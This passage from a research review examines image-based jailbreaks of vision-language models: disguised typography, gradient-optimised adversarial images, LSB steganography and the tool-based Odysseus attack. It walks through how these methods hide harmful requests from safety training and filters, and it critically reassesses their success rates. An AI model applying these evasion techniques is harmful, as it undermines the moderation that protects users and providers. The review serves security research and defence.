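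A further experiment on GPT-4o measured what each part of the attack contributes. FigStep, the starting point, succeeded on 34.0% of requests in this run. Mirroring the text raised the rate to 75.2%. Adding the fictional frame instead, with the text left readable, raised it to 89.8%. Combining the two raised it to 96.2%, and adding the hint raised it to 97.6%.

The typed story therefore had a larger effect than the disguised picture, and once the story was in place the disguise added only 6.4 points. The experiment did not test the same story with a typed request and no image, so the 97.6% is evidence of a weakness to elaborate framing and only partly of a weakness to images. In the visual cipher study by Azulay and colleagues, several models followed the text controls about as readily as the pictures, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that the image explains only part of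 the result.

The top score means that GPT-4o-mini judged a response to have carried out the harmful instruction without deviation. Nobody tested whether the instructions in those responses would work. A small language model can recognise a detailed, on-topic answer much more easily than it can check whether a chemical procedure is correct. The answers to the ten requests totalled about 2,300 words, compared with about 450 for FigStep, which GPT-4o mostly refused, but their length does not show that they were correct.

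The tests also provide little evidence about consumer products, because the team queried the models through developer interfaces without a system prompt, while an operator may add its own instructions and filters. The team acknowledges that checking outputs can stop the attack, because the model writes its harmful answer in plain language.

### Several images and distracting tasks

An attacker can disguise a request further by dividing it among several images so that no single image contains it, as Azulay and colleagues did with picture puzzles. A filter that checks the images one at a time would have to solve every puzzle and combine the answers with the typed prompt to find anything objectionable. However, the models often couldn't solve the puzzles either. Hiding the request better from a filter also makes the model more likely to miss it.

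This is also why such attacks developed from typographic ones when they did. Plain writing in an image can work against a model that reads poorly, because its safety training may not connect the writing with the requests it has learned to refuse. A model that reads well will recognise plain writing, but it can also follow instructions to reverse, decode or combine pictures. Early open models would have failed at many of these tasks.

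Dividing a request also gives the model more to do, which may weaken refusal. Wang and colleagues suggest that models lose track of their safety training when a prompt has many steps. If they are right, an attacker might not need to hide the request and could instead surround it with distracting tasks or pictures. The 89.8% success rate with fully readable text gives this some support, but the fictional frame also gave the model a reason to comply. A cleaner test would add harmless steps or irrelevant pictures to a readable request, with no story, and measure whether refusals fall.

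### How an optimised image works

An attacker who makes an adversarial image starts with a picture *x*, a typed request *q* and a response *y* that the model should not give. The aim is to find a change δ to the pixels that makes the response as likely as possible:

maximise log *p*(*y* | *x* + δ, *q*) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*.

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the response, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. With ε = 4, for example, a value of 200 can change to anything from 196 to 204. Some attacks drop this limit, so the image may look strange.

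A language model produces its response one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the target is a two-token opening that expresses agreement to help, and the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.02 and 0.5. The opening then has a probability of 0.01. If the optimised image raises both values to 0.9, the probability becomes 0.81. Many attacks aim mainly at such an opening because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue complying.

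The attacker has to work out which way to move each pixel value, and even a small picture has more than 100,000 of them. An attacker who could only run the model would have to change the values one by one, running it again each time, to plan a single small step. If the model is a chatbot that returns only text, the attacker can't even see the probability they are trying to raise. With the model's weights, the attacker can find the effect of each value in one calculation. This set of effects is called the gradient. The attacker then moves all the values slightly in the direction that makes the target response more likely, and repeats the calculation.

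A universal image is one that works for many requests. To make one, the attacker adds up the log probabilities over a list of requests and target responses. Adding them up over several models as well produces an image that attacks all of those models.

### Results on models with public weights

Several teams showed in 2023 and 2024 that the method works. Qi and colleagues optimised a single image that made a model comply with many different harmful prompts, and Carlini and colleagues used images to produce toxic text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues reviewed this work in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) and found it patchy. Most experiments used the same few models, such as MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, whose language models often had no safety training to defeat. Some papers did not report how often the models refused without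 an attack.

Schaeffer and colleagues then ran a much larger study of more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves. An image optimised for a single model always jailbroke that model, and optimisation took about as long whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. Attacking eight models at once took roughly as many steps as attacking one, and the resulting image worked on all eight, including with requests not used to optimise it.

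Newer open models are still far more vulnerable to image attacks than to plain typed requests. Zhang and colleagues report average success rates on MM-SafetyBench of 84.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 85.8% for InternVL3.5-8B and 98.0% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 5% to 6% for typed requests. On Qwen3-VL-8B, they also took two successful images and sampled 21 blends along a straight line between them, of which 12 worked. They then used optimisation to find a curved path between the same two images, and all 21 images sampled from it worked. A list of known attack images therefore can't protect a model, because an attacker can generate as many new ones as needed.

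### The dispute over transfer

An attacker without a commercial model's weights usually has to optimise an attack on an open model and rely on it transferring to the commercial one. Text attacks optimised on open models have transferred to commercial chatbots, and adversarial images have long transferred between image classifiers. Schaeffer and colleagues expected image jailbreaks to transfer too, but found that they almost never did. Images optimised on one model failed on other models, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Images optimised on eight models together failed on every model outside the group.

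The attacks transferred only between near-copies of the same model. The researchers attacked one of four models that began with identical components and differed only in their extra training data. On the other three, the share of responses that the judge scored as harmful and helpful rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. An image optimised on one version of a model also lost its effect as the model's training continued. Images optimised on eight near-copies transferred almost completely to a ninth, unless its developers had trained its adapter separately before training the rest of the model. This exception suggests that the adapter matters a lot to whether an attack transfers.

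Their tentative explanation is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A text attack of 20 tokens has at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has around 10²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The optimisation therefore easily finds an image that exploits quirks of the model being attacked, and nothing in the process favours one that also works on other models. They suggested that tighter constraints on the image might help, but did not claim that transfer is impossible.

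Niu and colleagues had reported transfer earlier in 2024, and differences in scoring may explain much of that disagreement. Niu's team counted any response that didn't begin with a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, even if it was nonsense. Schaeffer's team required a response to be harmful and useful to the attacker, and to be more so than with an ordinary image. They also took an example of successful transfer from the earlier paper and gave the same prompt to the same model without an image, and the model produced nearly the same harmful answer.

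UltraBreak, an attack that Cui and colleagues introduced in 2026, is the more serious challenge. They optimised one image on Qwen2-VL-7B and report that it transferred to models from other families. UltraBreak differs from the earlier attacks in two main ways. First, it constantly moves, turns and resizes the image during optimisation and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so fragile patterns don't survive. Second, it rewards responses that are close in meaning to the target, rather than requiring exact words. The finished image contains visible shapes that look like fragments of lettering, rather than imperceptible changes to a photograph. The team thinks these shapes transfer because most vision-language models have learned to read.

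UltraBreak pairs its image with a typed instruction about how to begin the answer. This instruction could cause some jailbreaks by itself, so Cui's team also tested the typed text alone. The table gives attack success rates in percent on models not used in the optimisation.

| Model | SafeBench, text only | SafeBench, with image | AdvBench, text only | AdvBench, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
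| Qwen-VL-Chat | 51.1 | 72.7 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.4 | 60.3 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 92.1 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 7.6 | 66.0 | 2.1 | 30.0 |

The image made little difference on LLaVA-1.6, which complied with the typed text about nine times in ten without it. The effect was large on the other three models, including GLM, which comes from a different developer than the model used for optimisation, so the attack does transfer between small open models. UltraBreak is less impressive as an attack, because FigStep did almost as well on SafeBench, averaging 66.5% across five such models compared with UltraBreak's 71.1%. UltraBreak's practical advantage is that one image works for every request, while FigStep needs a new one each time.

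#### Whether the two results conflict

The results of Schaeffer's and Cui's teams are compatible. Both teams counted an attack as successful only if the response contained harmful content, and both compared it with a condition without the attack. Their objectives differed much more than their scoring. Schaeffer's team optimised for exact responses with few constraints on the image. When Cui and colleagues removed the constraints from UltraBreak, its average success rate on AdvBench with unseen models fell from 57.6% to 29.9%, not far above the 25.5% for text alone. An older attack that they retested succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests with the model it was optimised on, but averaged 20.0% on other models, less than with no attack. These results largely agree with those of Schaeffer's team, which had proposed the kind of change that produced UltraBreak's improvement.

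The two studies also used different models. Schaeffer's models came mostly from one research collection, built to vary one component at a time, while Cui's were public releases from several developers. No experiment has run UltraBreak on Schaeffer's collection, so it is unknown how the choice of models affected the results.

UltraBreak's results on commercial models look much like the earlier failures. On GPT-5, the success rate was 24% with no attack and 26% with UltraBreak. These percentages fit a set of about 50 requests, in which case the difference is a single request. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. On three smaller commercial models, the average rose from 20.0% to 32.3%, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the image from that of the typed instruction. Cui and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the difference in size between Qwen2-VL-7B and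 the frontier models. Within the Qwen family, transfer improved when they optimised on a larger model and weakened when they attacked a larger one. But frontier models also differ in safety training and architecture, so optimising on a larger model may not be enough to make the attack transfer.

### Transfer with feedback from the target

Zhang and colleagues report the highest success rates for optimised images on current commercial models, 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated the images on Qwen3-VL-8B, but also trained two small classifiers for each target model, using attack images labelled by how that target responded. One classifier predicts whether the target will answer or refuse, and the other predicts whether an answer will be harmful. The optimisation then favours images that both classifiers predict will succeed.

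An attacker can collect those labels without access to weights, so this is still a black-box attack. Schaeffer's test differed because the attacker learned nothing from the target. The developer of a commercial model could also notice an account that sends a long series of attack images.

Readers have reason to treat these rates with caution until another team has checked them. The paper compares results on the two commercial models with FigStep, which doesn't show how often those models would have complied with the typed request alone. On the open models, the rates for typed requests are surprisingly low in the mildest categories, such as 2.4% for health questions on Qwen3-VL-8B. In Cui and colleagues' tests, six other open models complied with between 21% and 44% of MM-SafetyBench requests before any attack. Different models and a different judge could explain the gap. The paper also gives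 20 October 2026 as the end date of its experiments, which is later than its release.

### Misdescribed pictures are a different kind of transfer

Some papers report much higher transfer to commercial models, but for an easier goal. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs to make models describe a different scene, such as a market. They optimised the images on three versions of CLIP without querying the target models. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6.

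This is consistent with the failures to transfer jailbreaks. To make a model identify an image as a market, an attacker only has to make the image's features resemble those of a market, and different image encoders represent scenes in similar ways. Nie and colleagues measured this similarity between CLIP and the encoders of two open vision-language models. A jailbreak has to change how the language model responds to the features, and models seem to differ much more in how they respond. A reported figure for "transfer to GPT" can therefore mean that the model misdescribed a photograph while its refusals were unaffected.

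The two abilities could still be useful together. Nie and colleagues also got unsafe images past content moderation, so an attacker might use the same technique to hide a harmful picture from an image filter. The main weakness of optimised jailbreaks as attacks on a product is that the image does not hide the harmful request from a text filter in front of the model. In the experiments by Schaeffer's, Cui's and Zhang's teams, the user types that request in plain words.

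The usefulness of the responses is as uncertain here as it is for disguised text. Cui and colleagues scored responses with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how specific and convincing an answer is. With UltraBreak on AdvBench, the average was 0.79 for LLaVA-1.6 but only 0.19 for GLM-4.1V-9B. They conclude that the responses contain high-quality information. But a benchmark that doesn't check the facts will also give a high score to an answer that is specific and convincing but wrong.

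## Experiments with instructions hidden in pixel data

Steganography hides an exact message, which the receiver must know how to extract. Scientific American describes spies in New York who encoded messages in the pixels of ordinary-looking pictures on public websites. The recipient had to download a picture, convert it to binary and know which of the altered digits to read. In a steganographic jailbreak, the model or something connected to it has to extract the message. Two teams report success rates above 90% for such attacks on commercial models. In one case, the model may have got the message from the typed text rather than the image, and in the other, a program on the attacker's own computer extracted it.

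### Hiding a message in the last digit

Written as eight binary digits, the colour value 200 is 11001000 and 201 is 11001001. To hide a bit *m* (0 or 1) in the last digit of a value *v*, a program computes

*v*′ = 2⌊*v*/2⌋ + *m*,

which rounds *v* down to an even number and adds the bit. To recover the bit, another program checks whether *v*′ is even or odd.

For example, the letter A has the standard code 01000001. Suppose the first eight colour values of a picture are 200, 200, 201, 198, 197, 197, 196 and 199. After hiding the letter, they are 200, 201, 200, 198, 196, 196, 196 and 199. Four values have changed by 1, and the other four already had the right last binary digit. A 100-character request takes 800 bits, which fit in 267 pixels with three colour values each, or just over one row of an image 224 pixels wide.

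The message is hard to notice but easily destroyed, for example by resizing the image. Four neighbouring values of 201, 200, 201 and 201 hold the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1. Software that halves the width and height of the image replaces the four values with their average, 200.75, rounded to 201, which holds the single bit 1. If halves are rounded up, eleven of the sixteen possible patterns of four bits give 201, so nobody can recover the original four bits from it.

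JPEG compression does similar damage because it stores only an approximation of the picture. *Odysseus* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that this makes LSB data irretrievable. A few errors are enough to spoil a long message. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, an 800-bit message has a 0.99⁸⁰⁰ chance of arriving intact, or about 1 in 3,000.

Other steganography methods spread the message more robustly. In *Stego Battlefield*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared twelve of them and sent some of the resulting images through social media platforms. Heavy compression by a platform could destroy the hidden data, but some of it survived when the sender had trained the hiding program with a simulation of the platform's processing.

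### Whether a vision encoder can read the bits

An image encoder is useful because it gives similar outputs for similar pictures, but this makes it badly suited to reading LSB data. Changing a value from 200 to 201 flips the hidden bit but hardly affects the encoder's output, while changing it from 201 to 151 has a much larger effect on the output and leaves the bit the same. To read the message, the encoder would have to detect whether each of the hundreds of values in a patch is odd or even. Training on captioned pictures does not reward learning this, because no caption depends on it.

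Work on detecting steganography supports the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues write that ordinary image-classification networks were poor at detecting such weak signals, so researchers designed networks that first filter out the picture and amplify the noise. Those networks only have to decide whether an image contains hidden data, which is much easier than reading it.

A neural network can read hidden data if it is trained to. Sun and colleagues hid harmful instructions in photographs using five methods, then recovered them with each method's own decoder. The best method, CLPSTNet, recovered 98.3% of the instructions exactly on one set of photographs and 92.0% on another. HiDDeN and RoSteALS, which were designed for shorter messages, recovered no complete instructions. Since even purpose-built decoders can fail, a general image encoder without this training is much less likely to succeed.

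*Invisible Injections* (Pathade, 2025) claims that current vision-language models can extract and follow steganographically hidden prompts during normal image processing. This would be surprising for data hidden in the least significant bits (LSB) of pixels. To test it strictly, a researcher could hide a random string of letters in an image, turn off any tools that can run code, give no hint of the string in the typed text, and compare the model's answers with guessing. A positive result with a stronger embedding method would be less surprising, because larger changes to the pixels may leave patterns that the encoder can recognise.

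Pixel changes can also carry an instruction without any code for the model to decipher. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a faint text overlay to an image, then optimise small pixel changes until the image's features resemble those of a picture that shows the instruction. They report that this steers several closed models better than existing methods. The attack uses the encoder's ability to recognise writing, so it is closer to the optimised images in the previous section than to LSB steganography.

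If the system instead runs a short program to extract the bits, the program outputs text, which the model processes like any other text. The picture hides the request from a person and from a filter on the user's input, but the model's safety training can still make it refuse.

### The Implicit Jailbreak Attack

*Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim for an LSB jailbreak. The paper borrows its scoring method from a different team, the one behind Multi-Modal Linkage, and uses that team's attack for comparison.

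The attack has four parts. The team first uses a separate open model to find a string of characters that makes a harmful answer more likely, and attaches it to the request. A program then hides the request and the string in the last digits of an ordinary picture's pixel values. The typed prompt asks the model to extract the hidden message and act on it as part of a fictional project. If the attempt fails, another language model reads the response and revises the prompt.

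Wang and colleagues tested the attack on the 750 requests in HADES. They put two filters of their own in front of the target model. Each filter was a language model told to look for unsafe content, one in text and the other in images. A judge model scored the responses, and an attack counted as successful if any of up to five tries got the top score of 5, which is more lenient than allowing only one try. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and the last column gives the share of inputs that got past both filters, averaged over the three models.

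| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Passed both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Jailbreak Attack | 91.20 | 95.07 | 65.87 | 97.69 |
| Multi-Modal Linkage, mirrored text | 72.53 | 74.13 | 69.73 | 72.57 |
| FigStep | 3.20 | 4.80 | 33.20 | 49.96 |
| HADES | 3.47 | 2.93 | 4.13 | 7.02 |

The attack also did well on SafeBench and a reduced version of MM-SafetyBench, with success rates of 81% to 96% on the two commercial models and 63% to 66% on Qwen. The captions of the two results tables for these benchmarks appear to be swapped. The table captioned SafeBench reports a rate of 81.44%, which is impossible with SafeBench's 500 requests but fits the 1,180 in the reduced MM-SafetyBench.

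Much of the advantage over Multi-Modal Linkage came from the image filter. In a separate run on Gemini 1.5 Pro without filters, the new attack succeeded on 95.33% of requests and Multi-Modal Linkage on 93.33%. The filter could detect disguised writing in the Multi-Modal Linkage images and passed only 72.67% of them. It passed 96.67% of the pictures with LSB data, which look like ordinary pictures. A picture with no hidden data would presumably have passed just as easily, so passing the filter is not evidence that the model received the request from the picture.

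### Where the model got the message

The appendix gives a reason to doubt that the model read the hidden message from the image. The starting version of the typed prompt has places for a description of the hidden task and for an encoded copy of the message, which the model can use if it can't access the image. A model that received either one might be able to answer the request without using the image.

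In one published example, InternVL2.5-8B, an open model outside the main experiment, first wrote that it had no direct access to the image file and would use the encoded copy. It then stated the request correctly and answered it. Wang and colleagues present this response as a successful attack. They also show responses to the same prompt from GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models wrote that they had extracted the text, but they could have read it in the copy, and a model's account of how it found something is weak evidence.

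The paper does not establish how often the copy was present in the runs on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. If the typed prompt always contained it, the main results could come from the text rather than the image. Language models can decode common encodings, as Multi-Modal Linkage showed with base64, and a text filter that doesn't decode them will miss the request. The lower rate on Qwen fits this explanation and the team's equally well. The team's explanation is that Qwen is worse at decoding tasks.

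The attack's fictional frame and the repeated revision of its prompt in response to failures would matter even if the model never used the picture. In the Multi-Modal Linkage experiments, a similar frame had a larger effect than the disguised picture.

An ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to find out what each contributes, could have settled the question. Wang and colleagues ran one on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but they removed the rewritten prompt and the hidden data together:

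| Rewritten prompt | Hidden data in the picture | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 95.07% |
| Yes | No | Not reported |
| No | Yes | Not reported |
| No | No | 4.00% |

The drop from 95.07% to 4.00% could come entirely from the prompt. The results therefore don't support either of the team's conclusions, that the model needs the rewritten prompt to interpret the picture and that it needs the hidden data to get the request past safety training. Removing the optimised string lowered the rate to 87.87%, and removing the revisions lowered it to 81.60%, but these ablations don't support the conclusions either, because the string and the revisions would matter whether the message arrived in the picture or in the text.

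The most direct evidence that the model can read hidden text from the picture is a single harmless example. The team hid the word "Cat" in an image and asked GPT-4o to extract it. The model first reported gibberish, then answered "Cat" when the researchers made the length of the message clearer. It could have guessed, since "Cat" is one of the first words anyone would try for a three-letter example. A random three-letter string would have been a stronger test, because the chance of guessing it is 1 in 17,576. The team reports no other attempts and no test with an unaltered picture.

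The missing control would keep the typed prompt unchanged, including any encoded copy, and replace the picture with the original, which contains no hidden data. If the success rate stayed near 95%, the hidden data was not contributing to the attack. A second run would keep the hidden data but remove the copy and the description from the prompt. If the attack still worked, the model would have to be getting the message from the picture, either through its encoder or with a code tool. Repeating the run with tools switched off would show which.

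A conflict test would be even more revealing, and it needs no harmful content. The researcher would hide one harmless question in the picture, put an encoded copy of a different one in the text, and see which the model answers. Until someone runs tests like these, the results are good evidence that the whole package could jailbreak models of that period, but not that any of them read LSB data. Promptfoo's *Hidden Image Jailbreak*, a database entry on the paper, reports no independent reproduction.

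### Odysseus

Li and colleagues presented the Odysseus attack at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. It hides both the harmful request and the model's answer in pictures, so neither appears in plain language at any point in the exchange. They give the model a tool so that the attack does not depend on what an encoder can read.

The attack depends on function calling, which lets a developer connect a model to outside programs, called tools. The developer describes the tools to the model, which can call one by sending its name and inputs. The developer's computer runs the tool and returns the result to the model. In this case the attacker is the developer and supplies two tools, one that extracts hidden text from pictures and one that hides text in them.

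The attacker encodes the request, for example in base64, and hides it in one or more pictures. The model calls the extraction tool and receives the encoded request. It writes its answer in the same encoding and passes it to the hiding tool, which puts it into a new picture. The attacker then extracts and decodes the answer.

To hide the message, Li and colleagues trained two neural networks using a design based on HiDDeN. One network writes the message into a picture and the other reads it back. Training simulates common image edits between the two steps, so the networks learn an encoding that withstands them. This robustness reduces capacity. Odysseus stores about one bit for every 1,500 colour values, whereas LSB steganography can store a bit in each one. Odysseus also splits the message into short pieces, which may be why it succeeds with a design that recovered no complete instruction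 in Sun and colleagues' tests.

It also adds an error-correcting code called a Hamming code. The code adds *r* check bits to *k* bits of data, and each check bit records whether the number of ones in a particular group of positions is odd or even. When one bit flips, the checks that fail identify its position. The checks have 2ʳ possible outcomes, and these have to cover an error in any of the *k* + *r* positions as well as no error at all, so

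2ʳ ≥ *k* + *r* + 1.

Three check bits can protect four data bits, since 8 ≥ 4 + 3 + 1. The code cannot correct two flipped bits in the same block.

#### Results on four commercial systems

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 through their APIs. They used 50 requests from SafeBench and all 100 from JBB-Behaviors, another public collection, and allowed ten tries per request. A response counted as a success if it contained no common refusal phrase, a safety classifier rated it harmful, and a human reviewer agreed. The table also gives the average for a single try and the results with StrongREJECT as the judge, all in percent.

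| System and test set | Ten tries | Single try, average | StrongREJECT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SafeBench | 54 | 12.8 | 18 |
| GPT-4o, JBB-Behaviors | 50 | 16.2 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro, SafeBench | 72 | 41.6 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro, JBB-Behaviors | 90 | 61.5 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, SafeBench | 76 | 75.2 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, JBB-Behaviors | 85 | 77.1 | 85 |
| Grok-3, SafeBench | 98 | 78.8 | 92 |
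| Grok-3, JBB-Behaviors | 99 | 77.0 | 96 |

The abstract's "up to 99%" is the result for Grok-3. The average over all eight rows is 78% with ten tries and 55% with one. GPT-4o was much more resistant than the other models, and its results are the least certain. With StrongREJECT as the judge, Odysseus succeeded against GPT-4o on SafeBench 18% of the time, a lower rate than eight of the nine other attacks in the comparison. The much simpler attack from MM-SafetyBench reached 64%. Li and colleagues say that Odysseus had the highest success rate in almost every setting with this judge, but their table shows at least one other attack beating it on SafeBench for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

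#### What the pictures contribute

Li and colleagues compared Odysseus with a text-only version that encoded the request but didn't use steganography. The full attack succeeded more often on all four systems. They attribute this to providers checking the typed conversation much more closely than the data that passes between a model and its tools. This is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it for closed systems.

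If this explanation is right, however, the weakness is in how tools are checked and has little to do with images. The text-only version removed both the pictures and the delivery of the request through a tool. A better control would keep the tool and have it return the same encoded request without a picture, which is possible because the attacker writes and runs the tool and can make it return anything. The model would receive the same text in both cases, so any difference in success would show what the picture adds.

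Hiding the answer seems to add even less, because the model has to send its encoded answer to the hiding tool, which runs on the attacker's computer. The attacker therefore has the answer before the tool puts it into a picture. Hiding it could still help if a filter checks only the model's final reply, or if a third party is watching the conversation.

A comparison with StegoAttack, which hides a request in ordinary-looking text and leaves the model to find it, shows why the tool is so important. When Li and colleagues rebuilt StegoAttack, it failed on every SafeBench request with all four systems. StegoAttack's developers told them that it tends to work better on models with stronger reasoning. In Odysseus, the attacker's decoder recovers the hidden message, so the model never has to find it. Sun and colleagues miss this distinction when they describe what appears to be Odysseus as an attack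 in which error correction let the language model recover the hidden instructions.

#### Robustness and detection

Li and colleagues tested whether the hidden data would survive processing by cropping, resizing and compressing the pictures, shifting their colours, adding noise and blanking out patches. They report that the decoder still recovered between 92% and 100% of the characters at the strongest setting of each change. They resized the pictures only to between 0.8 and 1.2 times their original size, so the test doesn't show whether the message would survive the halving in the earlier example.

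Combined edits did much more damage. After three in a row, 90.67% of the bits were still correct but only 39.95% of the characters. A character is correct only if all eight of its bits are, and 0.9067⁸ is about 0.46, so a modest rate of bit errors ruins most of the text. The models could repair some of this damage. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the characters in encoded requests, the four systems still recovered between 93% and 100% of the words. Nobody tested them with the roughly 60% that three edits corrupted, and they seem unlikely to cope with that much.

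These tests may matter less than they seem to for the attack as built, because the model passes the extraction tool the picture's address, and the tool can fetch the original file from there. If the provider re-encodes its own copy, the file that the tool reads stays the same.

The claim that nobody would notice the changes is also weaker than it sounds, because the paper's two measures of how closely the altered pictures match the originals are inconsistent. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, was 0.836. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the average squared change in pixel values is smaller, was 68.6 decibels. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that ratio means an average squared change of about 0.009, less than a fiftieth of the roughly 0.5 caused by LSB steganography that fills a whole picture. If Odysseus changed pictures that little, their structural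 similarity would be almost exactly 1. Mixing up two scales for pixel values would explain the discrepancy, and would put the real ratio at about 20 decibels, low enough for the changes to be visible.

Automatic checks did badly. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the inputs, and four detectors of toxic or harmful text flagged none of the data passing through the tools, all of which was still encoded. Xu-Net, a network for detecting steganography, flagged 97.4% of the altered pictures but almost as many clean ones. Li and colleagues had trained it on images from six other methods, and Sun and colleagues found that such detectors do very well on the methods they were trained on but much worse on others. A detector trained on Odysseus images would be a fairer test of whether a provider that knew about the attack could detect the altered pictures.

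Most consumer chatbot users can't add such tools. Screenshots in the appendix, taken from the ChatGPT website in November 2024, appear to show the attack working without them. Li and colleagues attribute this to encoding and decoding mechanisms built into ChatGPT, but they don't identify the mechanisms or give a success rate. ChatGPT's ability to run code on uploaded files is a more likely explanation than its image encoder.

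## Tests of deployed models and products

The success rates in the previous sections mostly come from researchers who tested their own attacks. Other evidence comes from a competition in which many teams attacked the same models, a developer's tests before release, and researchers' attacks on products already in use. The evidence about products mostly concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

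### The ATLAS Challenge 2025

The ATLAS Challenge 2025, a competition to jailbreak vision-language models, drew 86 teams. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results. The organisers gave every team the same list of harmful requests. For each request, a team submitted an image and a typed message intended to make the models give a harmful answer on that subject. The top prize was $1,200.

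The first phase ran for three weeks from 26 March 2025 and used 180 requests in six categories. The requests came from a collection called SafeBench, which is not the SafeBench released with FigStep. The teams attacked two small open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, with full access to their weights. The best 20 teams then had about three more weeks for a second phase, with new requests in six harder categories and a third model whose internals they could not inspect.

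A single language model judged every response, giving a 1 if it was harmful and on the subject of the request, and a 0 otherwise. A team's score was its average attack success rate across the target models. The table gives the scores and ranks of the teams that finished in the top three of either phase.

| Team | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| You are the challenger | 66.67 (15th) | 93.56 (1st) |
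| SuperIdol'smile | 85.28 (6th) | 89.33 (2nd) |
| MR-CAS | 81.11 (9th) | 89.11 (3rd) |
| team_smarttack | 95.56 (2nd) | 80.89 (6th) |
| Renaissance | 94.17 (3rd) | 66.67 (8th) |
| team_palm17 | 96.95 (1st) | 66.22 (9th) |

The median score fell from 77.5 on the first leaderboard to 64.0 on the second. Ying and colleagues conclude that some attacks developed on the open models worked well on the black-box model, while others worked badly. The fall in scores is weak evidence for this, because the requests also became harder and the leaderboard gives only the average over the three models.

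That average does set a minimum for the third model. A team that succeeded on every request with both open models and on none with the third would score 66.67. The winning score of 93.56 therefore requires a success rate on the third model of at least

3 × 93.56 − 2 × 100 = 80.68%.

So the best attack clearly worked on a model that the attackers could not inspect. Each of the seven teams that scored above 66.67 must also have had some success against that model.

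The winners hid harmful questions in ordinary-looking diagrams such as flowcharts. They attribute their improvement between phases to moving some of their persuasive text from the image to the typed message, because the models understood typed text better. The winning score is good evidence that the models were vulnerable to images and text combined, but it doesn't show how much the images contributed.

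The entry from team_mmlab, which finished fifth in the competition, combined disguised lettering in the image, a harmless-sounding typed context and optimised pixel changes. The full attack succeeded on 91.6% of 350 requests to the Qwen model. The rate fell to 68.3% without the lettering and to 64.6% without the pixel optimisation, so both changes to the image mattered, at least on a model whose gradients the team had used. The team's competition score of 81.78 implies a success rate of at least 45% on the third model.

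The organisers found that their single judge had trouble with borderline answers, such as those where the harm was subtle or depended on context. They suggest using several judges or adding human review, and including a track for defenders in future competitions. They also conclude that defences need to analyse the image and text together, since many entries split the harmful request between the two.

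A competition like this measures what determined attackers can achieve. The second-phase scores are a poor guide to what a casual user would manage, because those teams had already beaten most of the field, had weeks to prepare, and could practise with full access to two of the three targets. The two open models also ran without the filters that a company might add to a product.

### OpenAI's tests of image inputs

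When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a short section on images. OpenAI gave the model disallowed requests that combined text and images, and measured the share of responses that its grading classified as safe. The company first used these tests for ChatGPT Agent, an earlier product.

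According to OpenAI, Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that followed in September, performed about as well as the GPT-5.6 models they replaced, but both improved significantly on erotic content.

These tests check whether safety training covers requests that involve images. A model needs that coverage to resist a hidden-image jailbreak, but the coverage is not sufficient, because a model can refuse one form of a request and follow another, as with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the symbol cipher. OpenAI describes the requests in its tests as disallowed but does not describe them as disguised.

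OpenAI tests jailbreaks separately and reports no figure for images alone in those tests. One test uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of them, depending on the category, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused between 5.8% and 59.0%. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist particular attackers.

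In a second test, the attacker holds a conversation with the model and adapts to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, so the test gets harder as *n* grows. Astra again did better than earlier models. OpenAI ran both jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the finished product, which a real user would also have to get past.

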